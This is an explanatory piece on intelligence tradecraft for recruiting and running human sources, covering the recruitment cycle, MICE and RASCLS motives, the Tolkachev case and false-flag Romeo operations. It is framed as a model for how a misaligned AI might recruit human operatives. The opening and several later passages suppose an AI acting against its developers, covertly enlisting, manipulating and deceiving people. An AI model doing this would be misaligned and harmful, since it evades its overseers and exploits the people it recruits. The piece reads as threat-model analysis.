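# Intelligence-agency recruitment and handling of human sources as a model for AI recruitment of operatives

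## How does an intelligence service recruit and run a human source?

Human intelligence is the collection of secrets through people, rather than through satellites or intercepted messages. Services rely on it because an officer posted to a hostile capital is watched and cannot walk into a weapons laboratory, while someone who works there can. Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI acting against its developers' wishes would need people for much the same reason, since it has no body. The long record of how intelligence services secretly find and direct such people makes the comparison useful. Intelligence services could also use AI to recruit sources. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a proposal for American intelligence from the think tank SCSP, describes AI systems that hold hundreds of early conversations with possible spies at once, which no human officer could do.

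The vocabulary is confusing, mostly because "agent" has several meanings. The principal is the party whose aims the work actually serves, such as the CIA or the Soviet KGB. An operative is anyone who carries out tasks for a principal that stays hidden, including couriers and saboteurs as well as spies. A source is an operative whom a service recruits to pass it secrets, and a case officer, or handler, is the intelligence officer who recruits or directs a source. Intelligence professionals call the source an "agent" or "asset", while films tend to call the officer an "agent". Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for American defense staff, defines an agent as someone who works under an intelligence organization's direction without being its officer or employee. But the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), America's wartime service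 and the forerunner of the CIA, often used the word for both officers and sources, as Burkett (2013) points out in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*. Software engineers use the word in a third sense, in which an AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and acts through tools. An AI agent is not necessarily a misaligned AI, which is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

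### The recruitment cycle

CIA officers think of recruitment as a cycle of six stages: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and either handing the source over to another officer or ending the relationship.

Spotting starts when analysts or policymakers want information and the officer has to find out who has it. According to Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, Cold War services identified these people by using classified phone books supplied by existing contacts, talking to foreign officials and following them. The Soviet manual discussed in ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026) listed not only senior officials and soldiers as targets, but also scientists and employees of major corporations. At this stage, the officer drops anyone who turns out to have no way to get the information.

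During assessment, the officer studies the candidate more closely to establish how much access they really have, what might motivate them (the usual list is money, ideology, coercion and ego, or MICE), and whether they could stand a double life. Services often used hidden microphones to learn private facts, which could include an unhappy marriage or doubts about the government. Cunliffe reports that only a fraction of the CIA's bugging operations returned anything meaningful. The former CIA officer Henry Crumpton spent six months on a risky one that produced nothing. Cunliffe describes a more general problem as the tradecraft paradox. In a closely watched city, an officer needs a good deal of trust in a candidate to justify the risk of getting close, but has few ways to build that trust without getting close. Many attempts should therefore stop at this stage, because the candidate is unsuitable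 or the officer suspects a dangle, a false volunteer sent by the opposing service.

Development is the slow stage. The officer becomes an acquaintance and then a friend, does small favors, and sees whether the candidate will do something small in return. Burkett gives the classic example of an office's internal telephone directory, which is worth little but is not public, so a person who hands it over has taken a step toward becoming a source. The officer is testing whether the candidate will accept any tasks at all. If the candidate declines or stops turning up, the attempt is over. The OSS taught its officers to leave themselves a way out in case this happened.

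The officer then explicitly asks the candidate to spy. Cunliffe considers recruitment the hardest part of espionage in many cases, because the officer and candidate have no earlier trust to draw on. Burkett adds the free-rider problem from economics, in which even a person who wants the regime to fall can do nothing and let others take the risk. The officer learns from the candidate's answer whether they will knowingly accept that risk. If the candidate refuses, the attempt ends, and the candidate now knows that the officer works in intelligence.

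Once a source agrees, handling begins. The officer trains the source to do the work, assigns tasks, collects the results and keeps watching for lost access, doubtful material and signs that somebody has noticed. The work is sometimes dull and sometimes frightening, and Burkett writes that some sources burn out or make so many mistakes that the officer has to suspend contact for the safety of both.

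Officers also move on to other postings and have to hand their sources over to a colleague, which tests whether a source is loyal to the service or only to the officer. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, Marc Polymeropoulos, who spent 26 years in the CIA, recalls a source who told him that he was really spying for Polymeropoulos and not for the US government. The bond that had made the recruitment possible also made the source difficult to hand over. Some sources have second thoughts when their officer leaves.

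The recruitment cycle suits sources of information, who are valuable because of jobs they must keep, sometimes for years. It fits people hired for action less well, since a saboteur may need access for only one evening. The OSS trained officers for the two kinds of work in separate branches, though each course borrowed from the other. Secret Intelligence taught recruitment, handling and communications, while Special Operations taught commando skills and how to lead resistance groups. A principal can see whether a warehouse burned, but may not be able to tell whether a stolen report is true. However, a fire starts an investigation at once, while the photographing of a document can go unnoticed for years. Much of what former officers have published about trust and long friendships concerns sources, and it applies only partly to people who do one job and disappear.

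### Volunteers

Many spies are walk-ins, who skip the first four stages by offering their services without any approach from an officer. For *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, written for a US Defense Department research center, Herbig (2017) used open sources to code the cases of 209 Americans. Volunteers made up 51% of those who began between 1947 and 1979, 64% of those who began in the 1980s and 59% of those who began from 1990 on. Her counts add up to 207 people whose start she could classify, of whom 120 volunteered, 30 were drawn in by friends or relatives and 57 were recruited by foreign intelligence services. The textbook cycle therefore describes only the last group, just over a quarter of the total.

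That share is probably too low for espionage as a whole. Herbig could count only people who came to public notice, and volunteers are easier to catch than sources chosen by a careful officer. Volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press has often reported that the FBI watches embassy doors and tries to tap embassy telephones. Of those who started in the 1980s, when many were young enlisted men looking for money, 39% were stopped by the authorities before they passed anything.

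Still, the pattern also appears where the CIA did the recruiting. By Cunliffe's account, it ran only a handful of sources inside Soviet Moscow, most of them volunteers. One was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, who in 1960 spent months passing letters to two American students and two businessmen before anybody put him in touch with a Western service.

With a walk-in, the officer can see motive and access from the start but must find out whether the offer is genuine. The officer may also have to turn a single sale into a lasting arrangement. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington intending to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and then persuaded him that they had a common interest in his safety. By Cherkashin's account, which Burkett quotes, Ames responded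 by writing down nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union, so that none of them could report on him.

### Adolf Tolkachev in Moscow, 1977–1985

Adolf Tolkachev, a radar engineer at a Moscow research institute, was among the people Ames named to the KGB. Royden (2003), in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, tells his story from CIA files that remain classified. Royden had been a senior counterintelligence official at the CIA and wrote for its journal, which is a reason for some caution about his praise, though he is frank about the agency's hesitations. David Hoffman's book *The Billion Dollar Spy* later covered the case at greater length, and Murphy (2015), in a review titled *America's Soviet Sweetheart*, considers it definitive.

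In January 1977 the CIA's chief in Moscow was waiting for fuel at a gas station that diplomats used when a man asked him in English whether he was American and left a folded note on the car seat proposing a confidential meeting. Headquarters decided not to reply because the man had given no name and no sign that he had access to secrets, the KGB regularly used fake volunteers, called dangles, to identify CIA officers and expel them, and the incoming secretary of state was about to visit. The man, whose name was Tolkachev, came back on 3 February and again two weeks later, when he wrote that he understood the fear of a provocation. The chief now wanted to answer, but headquarters forbade it. In May Tolkachev banged on the chief's car, and the chief ignored him.

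In December he handed a letter to a stranger who had stepped out of a car with American plates. It contained two typed pages on the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Gardner Hathaway, the new chief, argued for contacting him, and headquarters leaned toward agreeing but refused again in January 1978. Moscow had just expelled an American official, the CIA had lost two case officers from the city the year before, and the evaluators found the sample interesting but not gravely damaging to the Soviet Union. In February the Pentagon happened to tell the CIA how much it wanted intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics.

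On 16 February Tolkachev explained that the Americans were afraid to meet him without knowing who he was, but he was afraid to put his identity on paper. He gave them all but the last two digits of his telephone number and held up those two on pieces of plywood at a bus stop while Hathaway's wife drove past. Headquarters finally agreed to contact him, but Tolkachev's wife answered the first two calls. On 1 March, at his seventh approach, he handed over eleven pages with his name and address and wrote that he would give up if nobody replied. John Guilsher, a case officer who spoke fluent Russian, reached him by telephone four days later, fourteen months after Tolkachev's approach at the gas station.

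The CIA kept testing Tolkachev from a distance. Its handwriting specialists judged him intelligent, self-disciplined and suited to the work. Royden calls the analysis prophetic, but reading character from handwriting has little scientific support. Better evidence came in September 1978. After the CIA left him materials at a dead drop, a hiding place for passing things without a meeting, he sent three letters with hidden writing about Soviet radar and weapons-aiming systems, and these convinced senior managers. On New Year's Day 1979 he walked the streets with Guilsher for 40 minutes and gave him 91 pages of notes. A senior military reader compared the material with what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted communications. Everything that could be compared agreed, and the rest was information Moscow would badly want to keep secret. A service running a dangle has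 to give away some true information to make him believable, but it would be unlikely to give away this much.

CIA headquarters had planned to rely on dead drops, its normal practice in Moscow. Tolkachev argued for meeting in person, because an officer had to be free of surveillance either way and a package left at a dead drop could fall into the wrong hands. The CIA agreed, and its officers met him several times in the second half of 1979 and more than 20 times over the next five years. KGB surveillance was so heavy and irregular that the agency briefed several officers on the case, hoping one would be unwatched on the day of a meeting.

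Tolkachev and the CIA took more than a year to agree on his pay. He first asked for a six-figure sum, comparable to what he believed the Americans had paid Viktor Belenko, a pilot who had flown his MiG-25 to Japan in 1976. He later explained that he had meant six zeroes, which would put the sum in the millions. In December 1979 he accepted more than 100,000 rubles, admitted that his demands had been unrealistic, and said he wanted the money as proof that the CIA valued his work. His Soviet salary was about 350 rubles a month. By May 1980 they had agreed on a yearly sum equal to the US president's salary for 1979 and more for later years, most of it in escrow at 8.75% interest. The escrow also protected him, since an engineer with sudden wealth would attract attention. He still bought a car and a country house, although Royden finds no sign that either contributed to his exposure.

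In return, the CIA received hundreds of rolls of film and hundreds of handwritten pages. Tolkachev usually took documents home at lunchtime and photographed them, and at one meeting in June 1980 he delivered almost 200 rolls. Military representatives at a CIA seminar in 1979 estimated that his material had saved them up to five years of research and development. The Air Force reversed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its fighters. These assessments come from users who were pleased with the material, but American analysts were still working through his documents around 1990. The handover from Guilsher to a second case officer, on 14 October 1980, went smoothly, perhaps because Tolkachev's commitment had never depended on one friendship.

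From late 1981, tighter rules at the institute cut his output. In April 1983, security staff there asked for a list of everyone with access to a target-recognition system he had reported on a month earlier. Expecting arrest, he burned what he could of his spying equipment and put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in. The CIA learned of this only in November. The agency told him to stop taking documents home, but he kept asking for his camera back. He twice refused an escape plan because his wife and son did not want to leave the country and knew nothing of his work.

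The leak came from the CIA. Early in 1983 the agency had briefed Edward Lee Howard, a new officer it was preparing to handle Tolkachev in Moscow, and that April it dismissed him after problems in a security review. Howard met KGB officers in Austria in September 1984 and again in April 1985. Royden has little doubt that Howard betrayed Tolkachev, but cannot tell at which meeting. Ames independently gave the KGB Tolkachev's name in 1985. Tolkachev last met his case officer in January 1985. On 13 June, more than a dozen KGB men seized the officer at the site of the next meeting. The Soviet authorities executed Tolkachev in 1986.

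Any principal that works through other people, whether a government or an AI, has to find them, give them a reason to act, check what they deliver and hide the connection. Addressing one of these problems can make another worse. The CIA's checks nearly drove away a man who had approached the agency on his own, and the rubles it paid Tolkachev to show that it valued his work were also evidence that the KGB could have found in his apartment.

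## Why do people agree to spy?

A handler has little direct power over a source, who can stop coming to meetings or confess to the authorities. The handler's options depend largely on why the source agreed to spy. Intelligence officers usually sort the reasons into money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego, abbreviated as MICE. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list in print to the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979, though many officers probably thought along these lines already.

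### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

Money as a motive includes what it can buy, such as a child's education or a way out of the country. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, had been selling secrets to the Soviet Union for a decade by the time he retired. Wilder (2017) recounts in *Why Spy Now?* that because retirement threatened his access, Walker recruited a Navy friend on a 50/50 split, as well as his brother and his 20-year-old son. He also offered his daughter "a great deal of money" to find a communications job in the Army, and kept asking after she refused.

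A source who depends on the payments has to keep delivering, which gives the handler a simple form of control. But the arrangement may last only as long as the money does. Walker's ex-wife knew he was spying, and when he stopped her support payments she called the FBI, which arrested him in 1985. He blamed the Soviets for cutting off the money that had kept her quiet. A source who spies for cash may also consider a better offer.

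Ideology covers belief in a political system, a religion or another country's cause. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to spying for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no salary from Cuba. During that time, her agency gave her awards and promotions. At her sentencing in 2002, she said she had felt "morally obligated" to help Cuba defend itself. Burkett writes that counterintelligence officers fear ideological spies more than they fear mercenaries, and that most CIA recruiters can truly respect only this kind of source.

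A handler can ask a believer to take risks for years without creating a trail of unexplained wealth. But the handler has no salary to withhold, and a source who serves a cause can decide that the principal has betrayed it. Believers can also be hard to stop. Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and British intelligence, carried on after it was clear that the authorities were closing in on him. Burkett attributes this to how much he had already sacrificed.

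People who build AI may have their own version of this motive. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, thinks that MICE still applies to them but that many are conflicted about their work. Some might respond to the argument that the West has to beat China. Others see that rivalry as trivial next to the danger AI poses to humanity, and Mulligan expects them to want to hear that only the United States can develop AI carefully enough. He offers this as advice to recruiters and gives no case in which it worked, but it is plausible. A worried researcher could also be persuaded by a similar promise from a principal other than the United States.

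Coercion means forcing a person to spy by threatening exposure, prison or harm to somebody close to them. Compromise is the related case of a person who has already done something wrong and turns to a foreign service to escape punishment. In 1954 the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk to the British naval attaché in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in both countries. It used the photographs to make him spy, and he passed it naval secrets until the British arrested him in 1962. Wilder describes some services creating the vulnerability themselves, by running up a target's gambling debts or arranging a love affair with somebody they control.

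A threat can work on a person who feels no sympathy for the principal and does not need money. But it also gives the source a reason to do as little as possible and look for a way out. If the punishment for confessing looks more bearable than continuing, the source can confess and remove much of the handler's leverage.

Ego is the wish to feel important, clever or properly appreciated. William Kampiles joined the CIA in 1977, aged 22. The agency had turned him down for training as a case officer and given him a job in its operations center, which he considered beneath him. He resigned under pressure, and in 1978 he went to the Soviets in Athens and sold them the manual for the KH-11, an American spy satellite, for $3,000. By Wilder's account, he vaguely imagined this would persuade the CIA to take him back and send him out as a double agent.

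Handlers can satisfy a source's ego with praise and assurances that the work is making history. They have to offer plenty of both, because the source must keep these achievements secret and may badly want to tell someone. After returning to the United States, Kampiles told a former CIA colleague that he had been in contact with the Soviets, and then wrote about it in a letter when the colleague asked him to.

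Some versions of the list replace ego with excitement, although Burkett thinks most spying is too dull for excitement to keep anyone motivated. He also puts revenge under ego. Others treat grievance as a separate motive, and Herbig defines it as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually about a job. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, retired in 1989 unhappy with the terms and took home classified papers on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programs. He later offered them for $100,000 to buyers who turned out to be working for the FBI.

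A handler can give an aggrieved person a sympathetic hearing and a chance for revenge. But anger may fade, or the source may feel avenged after one delivery, and Burkett doubts that anger can sustain decades of spying. Charlton's case also shows how hard the headings are to apply. He may have taken the papers out of resentment, but he also wanted a great deal of money for them.

### From buying people to influencing them

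American recruiters have sometimes put other motives ahead of money. The OSS's list of recruitment advice for wartime trainees ended with an instruction, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. Its officers appealed to patriotism in occupied countries, where the enemy was in plain sight and neighbors increasingly expected some proof that a person was not a collaborator. In the same list, the OSS also advised trainees to vary the appeal, for instance by using religious grounds with a priest, and to let the candidate make any concrete suggestion in the early stages.

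This advice rested more on experience than on research. Burkett notes that recruitment and handling took up only two of the 50 blocks of instruction at the OSS's advanced school. The advice also suited the war better than the Cold War, when the CIA wanted officials of governments that were not about to fall. Many of these officials had careers and families to think about. An officer who followed the OSS rule strictly would have made little sense of Tolkachev, who wanted his fortune as a sign of respect.

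Burkett objects that MICE leads officers to misread people like this. An officer who decides that a source is spying for money may treat a committed person as hired help. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, who ran operations after the Second World War and repeatedly saw American case officers cut off a source's funds to enforce discipline. Felix thought this turned the source into a mere pensioner, whose information was often highly unreliable. Burkett also complains that all four of its headings draw attention to weaknesses. Officers who think this way look for something to exploit, argue about how much control they have, and can come to see their sources as defective people who need punishing.

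MICE is also better at explaining how spying starts than why it continues. Aldrich Ames needed cash, but that alone does not explain why he went beyond the single sale he had planned. Burkett thinks he continued because of how the KGB officer treated him. Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, which stands for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. The psychologist Robert Cialdini set out these six principles in a 1984 book about how salespeople, fundraisers and con artists get others to say yes.

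Reciprocation is the sense of obligation that follows a favor. A candidate who has had help with a visa has a reason to meet the officer again and may feel bound to do something in return. A concession can have the same effect. Cialdini describes a Boy Scout who tried to sell him a five-dollar circus ticket, then offered chocolate bars at a dollar each. Cialdini says he doesn't like chocolate, but he bought two because the boy seemed to have given way and he felt he should do the same. A source may likewise agree to a modest task because the officer has retreated from a larger one.

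Authority makes people more willing to follow instructions. A source takes frightening risks without knowing all the dangers, so it helps to believe that the officer knows more and has a powerful organization behind him. The OSS had likewise told its trainees that "prestige counts heavily". In Burkett's view, a handler who threatens to withhold money has failed to build this kind of influence.

Scarcity makes an opportunity more attractive because it may soon disappear. In espionage, scarcity helps the officer overcome the free-rider problem, since a potential source who thinks the chance is brief has to make a decision.

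The principle of commitment and consistency is that people want to act in line with what they have already said and done. Someone who has handed over the office telephone directory finds it harder to think of themselves as a person who would never share information. Burkett's main example comes from the Korean War, when Chinese interrogators had American prisoners write that life in the United States was imperfect, and then expand on and defend the statement. Some eventually said on film that they had dropped germ bombs. Albert Biderman, whose study of these prisoners Burkett cites, listed isolation, exhaustion and threats among the interrogators' methods, so Burkett's claim that they used no threats or torture is too generous.

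Liking is the simplest of the six. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the CIA in Vienna in the 1950s, and the usual explanation is that he had both a wife and a mistress to support. Burkett adds that Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him strongly of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter also helped Popov look competent at his job and encouraged his belief that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants.

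Social proof, the tendency to copy others when unsure how to behave, is hard to use in espionage because a source cannot see any other sources. The officer can only describe people who made the same choice, and the source has to take the officer's word for it. Burkett argues that the presence of an officer backed by an organization also reassures the source that spying is the right thing to do.

RASCLS explains better than MICE what happens between two people over months of meetings. Burkett says that decades of experiments support it, but those experiments mostly tested everyday requests, such as buying chocolate, which are very different from asking someone to risk execution. His evidence from espionage consists of famous cases that he reinterprets after the fact. Nobody has published a comparison of officers trained in the two approaches. The six principles also describe ways of influencing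 a person more than reasons for spying, so they need not replace MICE. Popov, for example, could have both needed the money and liked Kisevalter. The principles explain walk-ins least well, because walk-ins have made up their minds before meeting a handler.

### What the American cases show

Herbig's study of 209 Americans also provides the largest public count of motives. When a person seemed to have several, the coders chose the main one, which Herbig calls a subjective judgment because they had not interviewed the spies. The table shows how many people had each motive as their only or main one, by the period in which they began spying.

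| Only or main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the leading motive in all three periods. Its share rose from 44% in the first to 63% in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, and then fell to 37%. Only four people in the study made a million dollars or more, including Walker and Ames. Among those whose payments Herbig could establish, 35% of the first group received nothing, as did 60% of the second and 68% of the third. The authorities stopped about half of the unpaid before they delivered anything. Another quarter acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for money.

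Divided loyalties became almost as common a motive as money after 1990. Herbig uses the term for putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. She suggests that easier travel and communication help people keep their foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now have access to secrets. Immigration explains only part of the increase, since 13 of the 30 people in the latest group who had this motive, whether primary or secondary, were born in the United States. The definition of espionage also widened. Classic spying made up about 95% of cases in the first two periods but only 78% in the third, which includes more leaks, illegal exports and unregistered work for foreign governments. Some of the change in motives may therefore come from counting different crimes.

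The most recent figures have also changed between editions of the study. The Washington Times (2008) reported that, in an earlier edition, 17 of the 37 people who had spied since 1990 acted mainly from ideology or foreign allegiance, and only 10 mainly for money. Nine years later, the group had grown to 67 people, and money was the more common main motive by one person. Herbig had warned in 2008 that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to reveal a trend.

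Ingratiation, the wish to please a particular person, is not one of the MICE motives. It was the main motive for only 19 people, but the number motivated at least partly by it rose from 6 in the first period to 22 in the third. These people often said they were just helping a husband, a lover or a friend. Ingratiation is especially common among people drawn in by friends or relatives, while disgruntlement and revenge are far more common among volunteers. Recognition shows a similar pattern, rising from 2 people to 18 when secondary motives are counted.

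People usually have more than one motive for spying, as 45 of the 67 people in the latest group did. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, gave classified information to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who secretly worked for China. Kuo paid him in cash, covered his gambling trips to Las Vegas and talked of making him a partner in a consulting firm. Herbig lists Bergersen's motives as money, the wish to please a generous friend, and the hope of a better career. It is hard to say whether he would have spied if any one of these had been missing. Money may also matter as a sign of success. Ames later said that his money showed he was "not a failure".

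### Are coerced sources the least reliable?

According to Burkett, CIA training actively discourages coercion because it often produces angry, resentful people who do just enough to avoid punishment. He adds that they may betray or attack an officer who has to meet them in a foreign country, where both are breaking the law. The CIA is drawing on its own experience, and the reasoning is largely sound, since a handler can rarely tell how hard a source is trying and an unwilling source can hold back a great deal without getting caught.

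Herbig's figures support the CIA's view less than they first seem to. Coercion was the main motive for only five of her 209 people, and for none who began after 1979, but she attributes the decline to the loss of two kinds of leverage. After the Berlin Wall fell, communist governments could no longer threaten the relatives of people in the West, and growing acceptance of homosexuality in the United States made blackmail over it less effective. Her data can't be used to determine whether the coerced people produced worse material than the others. They also leave out anybody who reported a threat, so they can't be used to estimate how often coercion fails at the start.

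Some evidence suggests that coercion can produce useful sources. Vassall supplied the KGB for years, although it also paid him, and the money may have made the arrangement easier to bear. American police forces and the FBI regularly get informants to cooperate by offering to overlook a crime or reduce its consequences. Unlike a foreign case officer, however, they have the law on their side, and the informant has no higher authority to turn to. Coercion probably works best when the handler can keep up the threat and check the result, as with a demand for a particular document, and worst when the handler needs initiative or an honest opinion. The claim that coerced sources are the least reliable is plausible, but no published study has compared their work with that of mercenaries or believers.

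### Interviews with convicted spies

Court papers and newspapers reveal little about what a person was thinking. In 1983 the American intelligence agencies began Project Slammer, in which researchers interviewed imprisoned spies, tested them psychologically and talked to people who knew them. According to Wilder, they interviewed more than 40 spies. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) covers the early work, when all the subjects were men and most had volunteered.

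The men remembered seeing themselves as special and deserving people who were being treated badly. Their options had seemed to narrow until espionage looked reasonable. They thought of it as a victimless crime, and security was so easy to get around that some concluded the information could not be very important. Most did not consider themselves traitors. They felt remorse only after their arrest, and then mainly about their own and their families' suffering.

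Perhaps the most useful finding is that the subjects had almost invariably thought of spying only after they were already in a position of trust, so even a perfect screening interview at hiring might have found no intention to spy. Many were anxious at the first contact with the foreign service and then grew used to it, but for some the glamour wore off and they wanted to stop. Some thought about turning themselves in but did not know how to do it without facing the full punishment.

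Wilder draws on this research and on case studies to argue that espionage requires all three of the following: a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity. The personality traits she describes are psychopathy (a lack of remorse, with a taste for risk and manipulation), narcissism, and an immaturity in which fantasy takes the place of reality. All three involve grandiosity. Her examples are Walker for psychopathy, Kampiles for immaturity and, for narcissism, Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who spied for Israel and had told fellow students years earlier that he worked for Israel's intelligence service.

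Such people tend to bring crises on themselves, and a crisis weakens their judgment when they most need it. The crisis may be a looming bankruptcy or divorce, or a rage that nobody else can see. The opportunity is a buyer who seems safe. Wilder thinks the internet has changed this element most, because a person can now look for a buyer without going near an embassy. A desperate person is easier to recruit, but once the spying starts, desperation leads to mistakes, so the handler tries to ease the crisis.

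Wilder's account improves on a list of motives because it tries to explain why one of the many people who have debts or hate their boss acts on a particular day. She excludes spies who act from conscience, and warns that the account will not fit even some of the self-interested ones.

### Can these accounts predict who will spy?

All of this research depends on spies who were exposed. People who spend wildly or boast are easier to find, so the research may overstate how often people spy for money or ego and undercount those who quietly spy out of belief. The subjects are also Americans who betrayed the United States or tried to, while a CIA officer who uses MICE or RASCLS is usually trying to recruit a foreigner, whose motives may differ.

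Spies' own accounts of their motives are also hard to trust. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer arrested in 1996 for selling secrets to Russia, wrote from prison that greed had never motivated him and that he had acted for his children and his future. While serving his sentence, he sent his youngest son to collect more than $47,000 from Russian officials and called the money a pension. Prisoners have reason to make their motives sound better than they were, and some may come to believe their own accounts. Outside researchers would have found these accounts hard to check. The declassified memo in the CIA's *Project Slammer* file describes an official who wanted "subtle control" over interviews with the convicted spies, although it was unclear how much control the law allowed.

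Even accurate descriptions of past spies would be poor predictors of who will spy. Only a third of Herbig's 209 people reportedly had trouble with debt, and only about a tenth had marital problems in the months before they began spying. Without the same figures for colleagues who never spied, we can't tell whether either number is unusual.

The rarity of spies makes the problem much worse. In 2015 about 1.22 million people in the United States held active top secret clearances. Suppose 20 of them were spies, the number of people the FBI arrested for espionage in 1984 and 1985 combined. Suppose also that some warning sign identified all 20 and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, which would be remarkably accurate. It would still put about 12,200 innocent people under suspicion, or about 610 for every spy. Wilder acknowledges this difficulty. Much of her advice is about helping troubled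 employees through a crisis, which is worth doing even for the great majority who would never have spied.

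## How are people recruited without knowing whom they serve?

An intelligence service can hide its identity to recruit people who would refuse if they knew who was asking. For example, a West German secretary who would never have spied for East Germany might have agreed to help if told the work was for Denmark. The service can also lie about the work's purpose, or hide that it has anything to do with intelligence.

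In false-flag recruitment, the operative knows they are secretly working for somebody but is wrong about who the principal is. Other operatives know the principal but are wrong about the purpose. An unwitting operative doesn't know there is a hidden principal and may think the work is an ordinary job. Some saboteurs hired online in Europe did not know they were working for Moscow, and a worker hired through a website may be unable to tell whether the employer is an AI.

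A single operation can involve more than one of these mistakes. In 2011, while looking for Osama bin Laden, the CIA had Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani doctor, run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from the children in a walled compound. Afridi reportedly knew that he was helping the CIA but not whom it was looking for. The nurses who went door to door thought they were just vaccinating people.

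Fronts and cut-outs also hide a principal, but they need not deceive the operative. A front is an organization that claims to be independent but is secretly controlled by a principal, and some of its staff may know this. A cut-out is a go-between who keeps two members of a network from knowing each other. A source who delivers documents through a cut-out may still know the documents are going to Moscow. Lying about the purpose is simpler because it requires no disguise. A case officer can admit to working for the CIA but lie about what the agency will do with the information.

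### Posing as another country's officers

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used false flags on women who worked for the West German government and NATO. Markus Wolf, who ran its foreign intelligence branch, sent men known as Romeos to start relationships with them. According to the CIA's *Romeo Spies*, one of these men, a theater director, went to Paris in 1961 to approach an interpreter at NATO's command center after three other Romeos had failed. She believed he was a Danish military intelligence officer and passed him secrets when he visited. She was a devout Catholic and came to feel so guilty about the affair and the spying that she wanted to confess. The Stasi had one of its own people pose as a Danish-speaking priest and hear her confession. He absolved her and encouraged her to carry on.

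Helge Berger, a secretary in the West German Foreign Ministry, believed that her boyfriend was a South African working for British intelligence. A supposed senior British officer flew to Frankfurt to debrief her, but he was a German former prisoner of war who spoke fluent English. Berger supplied thousands of documents over six years. Denmark and Britain were allies of West Germany, which probably made the spying feel less like treason.

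Other women did not know that spying was involved. The NZ Herald describes research by the historian Gunnar Take, who identified the first Romeos from a 1974 Stasi thesis and years of work in other archives. One was Albert Weissbach, who posed as a salesman and began a relationship with Erna Knaupmeier, a telephonist in the chancellor's office. She reported the relationship to her superiors, who ran a background check and found nothing because he had taken his stepfather's surname. Weissbach seems to have delivered little useful intelligence in seven years, but through Knaupmeier he met Margarete Breitbach, a better-placed secretary, and the Stasi sent another Romeo, Herbert Söhler, to court her.

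In 1959, after about two years together, Söhler told Breitbach that he was a spy for the Soviet Red Army. He said that he was gravely ill and had to leave for treatment in the Soviet Union, and that nobody would believe she hadn't known. This false flag was hardly more attractive to her than the real one would have been, but she agreed to help out of fear and affection. She supplied only minor material for a few months before leaving her job and marrying a former boyfriend.

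It is hard to say how many of the women were really deceived. A defendant had good reason to tell a court that she thought she was helping an ally, and East German officials destroyed most of the Romeo operation's records in the months after the Berlin Wall fell. The CIA also writes that, more often than not, the women began to suspect their Romeos worked for the other side. Some may have kept up the story because they found it easier to live with than the truth.

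The evidence for a more recent case is much weaker. In January 2012 the historian Mark Perry reported in *Foreign Policy* that officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a Sunni militant group that carried out attacks in Iran. In the version republished by KPBS (2012), Perry relies on two American intelligence officials who described memos from the last years of George W. Bush's presidency. The officials said the Israelis had carried American passports and plenty of American dollars.

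The choice of flag would make sense because a Sunni militant might accept help from the United States but not from Israel, and if Iran captured him, he would name the CIA. The blog emptywheel, in *Foreign Policy's "False Flag"*, objected that a false-flag operation is usually designed to make the public blame somebody else, which is not what Perry described. The phrase has both meanings. In recruitment, it refers to deceiving the recruit, although the public may end up blaming the wrong country too.

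Israel denied the story. WBUR (2012) discussed it with Perry on air and later passed on a listener's complaint that the program should have mentioned the denial and Perry's past ties with Palestinians. Those ties do not make his account false, but it remains an allegation. Nobody has published the memos, and American officials had a reason to blame Israel for contacts with a group that Iran accused Washington of supporting.

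### When the foreign handler is the FBI

The best evidence that false flags can work comes from American courts, because the FBI records its stings for use at trial. Its targets have included one of its own agents, Earl Pitts, who sold secrets to the KGB and its Russian successor between 1987 and 1992. In 1995 the former Soviet diplomat who had first put Pitts in touch with the KGB, now cooperating with the FBI, came to his house and said he had brought a visitor from Moscow. Pitts had worked in counterintelligence and must have known that such stings existed, but over the next 16 months he gave documents to people he took for Russian officers and accepted $65,000 from them. He pleaded guilty in 1997 and received a 27-year prison sentence.

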